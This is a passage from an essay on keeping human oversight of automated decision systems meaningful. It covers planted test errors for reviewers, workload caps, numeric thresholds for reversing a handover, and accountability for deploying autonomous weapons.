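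Having the doctor do the whole job in every case takes a lot of time, but it would keep doctors in practice and show the hospital how well they decide unaided. The hospital would then have a current baseline for the next handover, rather than one that had become outdated without anyone noticing. The method suits a scan that can wait, but it would be dangerous for an alarm that needs an answer in seconds.

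Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still checking. A hospital needs roughly 72 of them per reviewer to measure a catch rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points. At 200 seconds each, they take the reviewer four hours, a small burden if spread over several months. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Sterz and colleagues report that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later.

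The right cap on how much one person oversees depends on how quickly their performance falls as the workload grows. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee, but gives no number. American rules already limit laboratory staff who screen cell samples for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours. Without research on the particular task, a cap is a guess, though probably better than no limit.

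A program can also reduce the number of cases that need a person. In one method Sterz and colleagues describe, the program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The program decides alone if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people and program together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set, although this restriction prevents the person from giving the right answer when the set omits it.

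Practicing without the machine could plausibly help people keep their skills, but, as the colonoscopy studies showed, there is little direct evidence that it does. Since 2013, US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. This may preserve pilots' flying skill without preserving their ability to notice an autopilot's mistakes.

Limits on place and time work even if nobody is watching. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second can travel 30 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 3 kilometres in two, so the shorter limit cuts the area within its reach by 99%. It also leaves less time for civilians to enter the area after the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings too, for example by giving separate lanes to automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. But somebody has to know which limits to set, and Wood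 and Rebera warn that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make. If they don't, they cannot know which conditions to avoid.

Naming an official to approve each extension of authority is easy, so there is a danger that the approval becomes a formality. An official who cannot refuse an extension, or who sees only the supplier's figures, would be another person in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they had little control over. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer therefore apply to the official too. One of these is fitting intentions, which are harder to keep if the official's bonus depends on the extension.

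The conditions for reversing a handover need to be stated in numbers. Suppose a hospital expects a program to err in 4% of cases and thoroughly checks 250 of its decisions each month. It could agree beforehand to restore full review after any month with 18 or more errors. If the program still errs in 4% of cases, that will happen by chance in about 1% of months. If the error rate has doubled to 8%, the rule has about a 70% chance of detecting the change in one month and more than 90% within two. Because the threshold was agreed beforehand, a manager who sees 18 errors can't argue that the month was exceptional. The rule works only if the hospital still has enough doctors to carry out the review.

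### When control has to come earlier

Several of these measures work only if someone can usefully examine individual cases, and often no one can when the machine is very fast or very reliable. Airliners carry a system that tells two aircraft on a collision course how to avoid each other, and pilots normally follow it in a split-second emergency. A pilot who paused to form an independent opinion could cause a crash. When a machine makes almost no mistakes, a reviewer may introduce more errors than she removes. Even Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, because too much human involvement could make them worse.

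On this view, people exercise real control when they design a machine and decide where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda, who applies this view to weapons. He argues that if commanders follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, an autonomous weapon will operate only where it behaves as they intend, and any misuse will be traceable to them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come long before the act, but they doubt that following existing procedures is enough. A commander would need to understand how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could take over its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. She can complete every required form without understanding these things. The objection is therefore right about the timing of control, but it does not show that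 anyone has control.

If control lies in deciding how to deploy a machine, the people who make that decision must be accountable for it. Before the machine is used, someone with the power to refuse its deployment should record the evidence for using it, its known failures, and where it may operate. That person must then receive reports of failures. In the San Francisco hospital, this would mean showing the people who set the alarm limits how often each alarm sounds and how often it is right. They would also need the power to change the settings for all 77 beds, and if they did not change them, they would have to explain why to patients, regulators and investigators.

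The staff at the scene would answer for less. They would still have to follow the limits and report problems, but an organisation that says it controls a machine through its design cannot also blame a nurse for failing to stop it in three seconds. Airline pilots checking an aircraft before a flight are in a similar position. They depend on engineers and inspectors for much of what they know, so the manufacturer has to make a proper check possible. If it does not, it may be responsible for a later accident.

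Opaque systems remain the hardest case. Wood and Rebera think that experienced people with good judgement can still use such systems responsibly if they know at least the minimum about what the systems do. That is more convincing when mistakes come to light quickly and someone can correct them. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on tasks that nobody can undo, and killing is the clearest example. If no one can describe the mistakes an autonomous weapon is likely to make, no one satisfies the tracing condition when it is launched, not even the person who signed the launch order.
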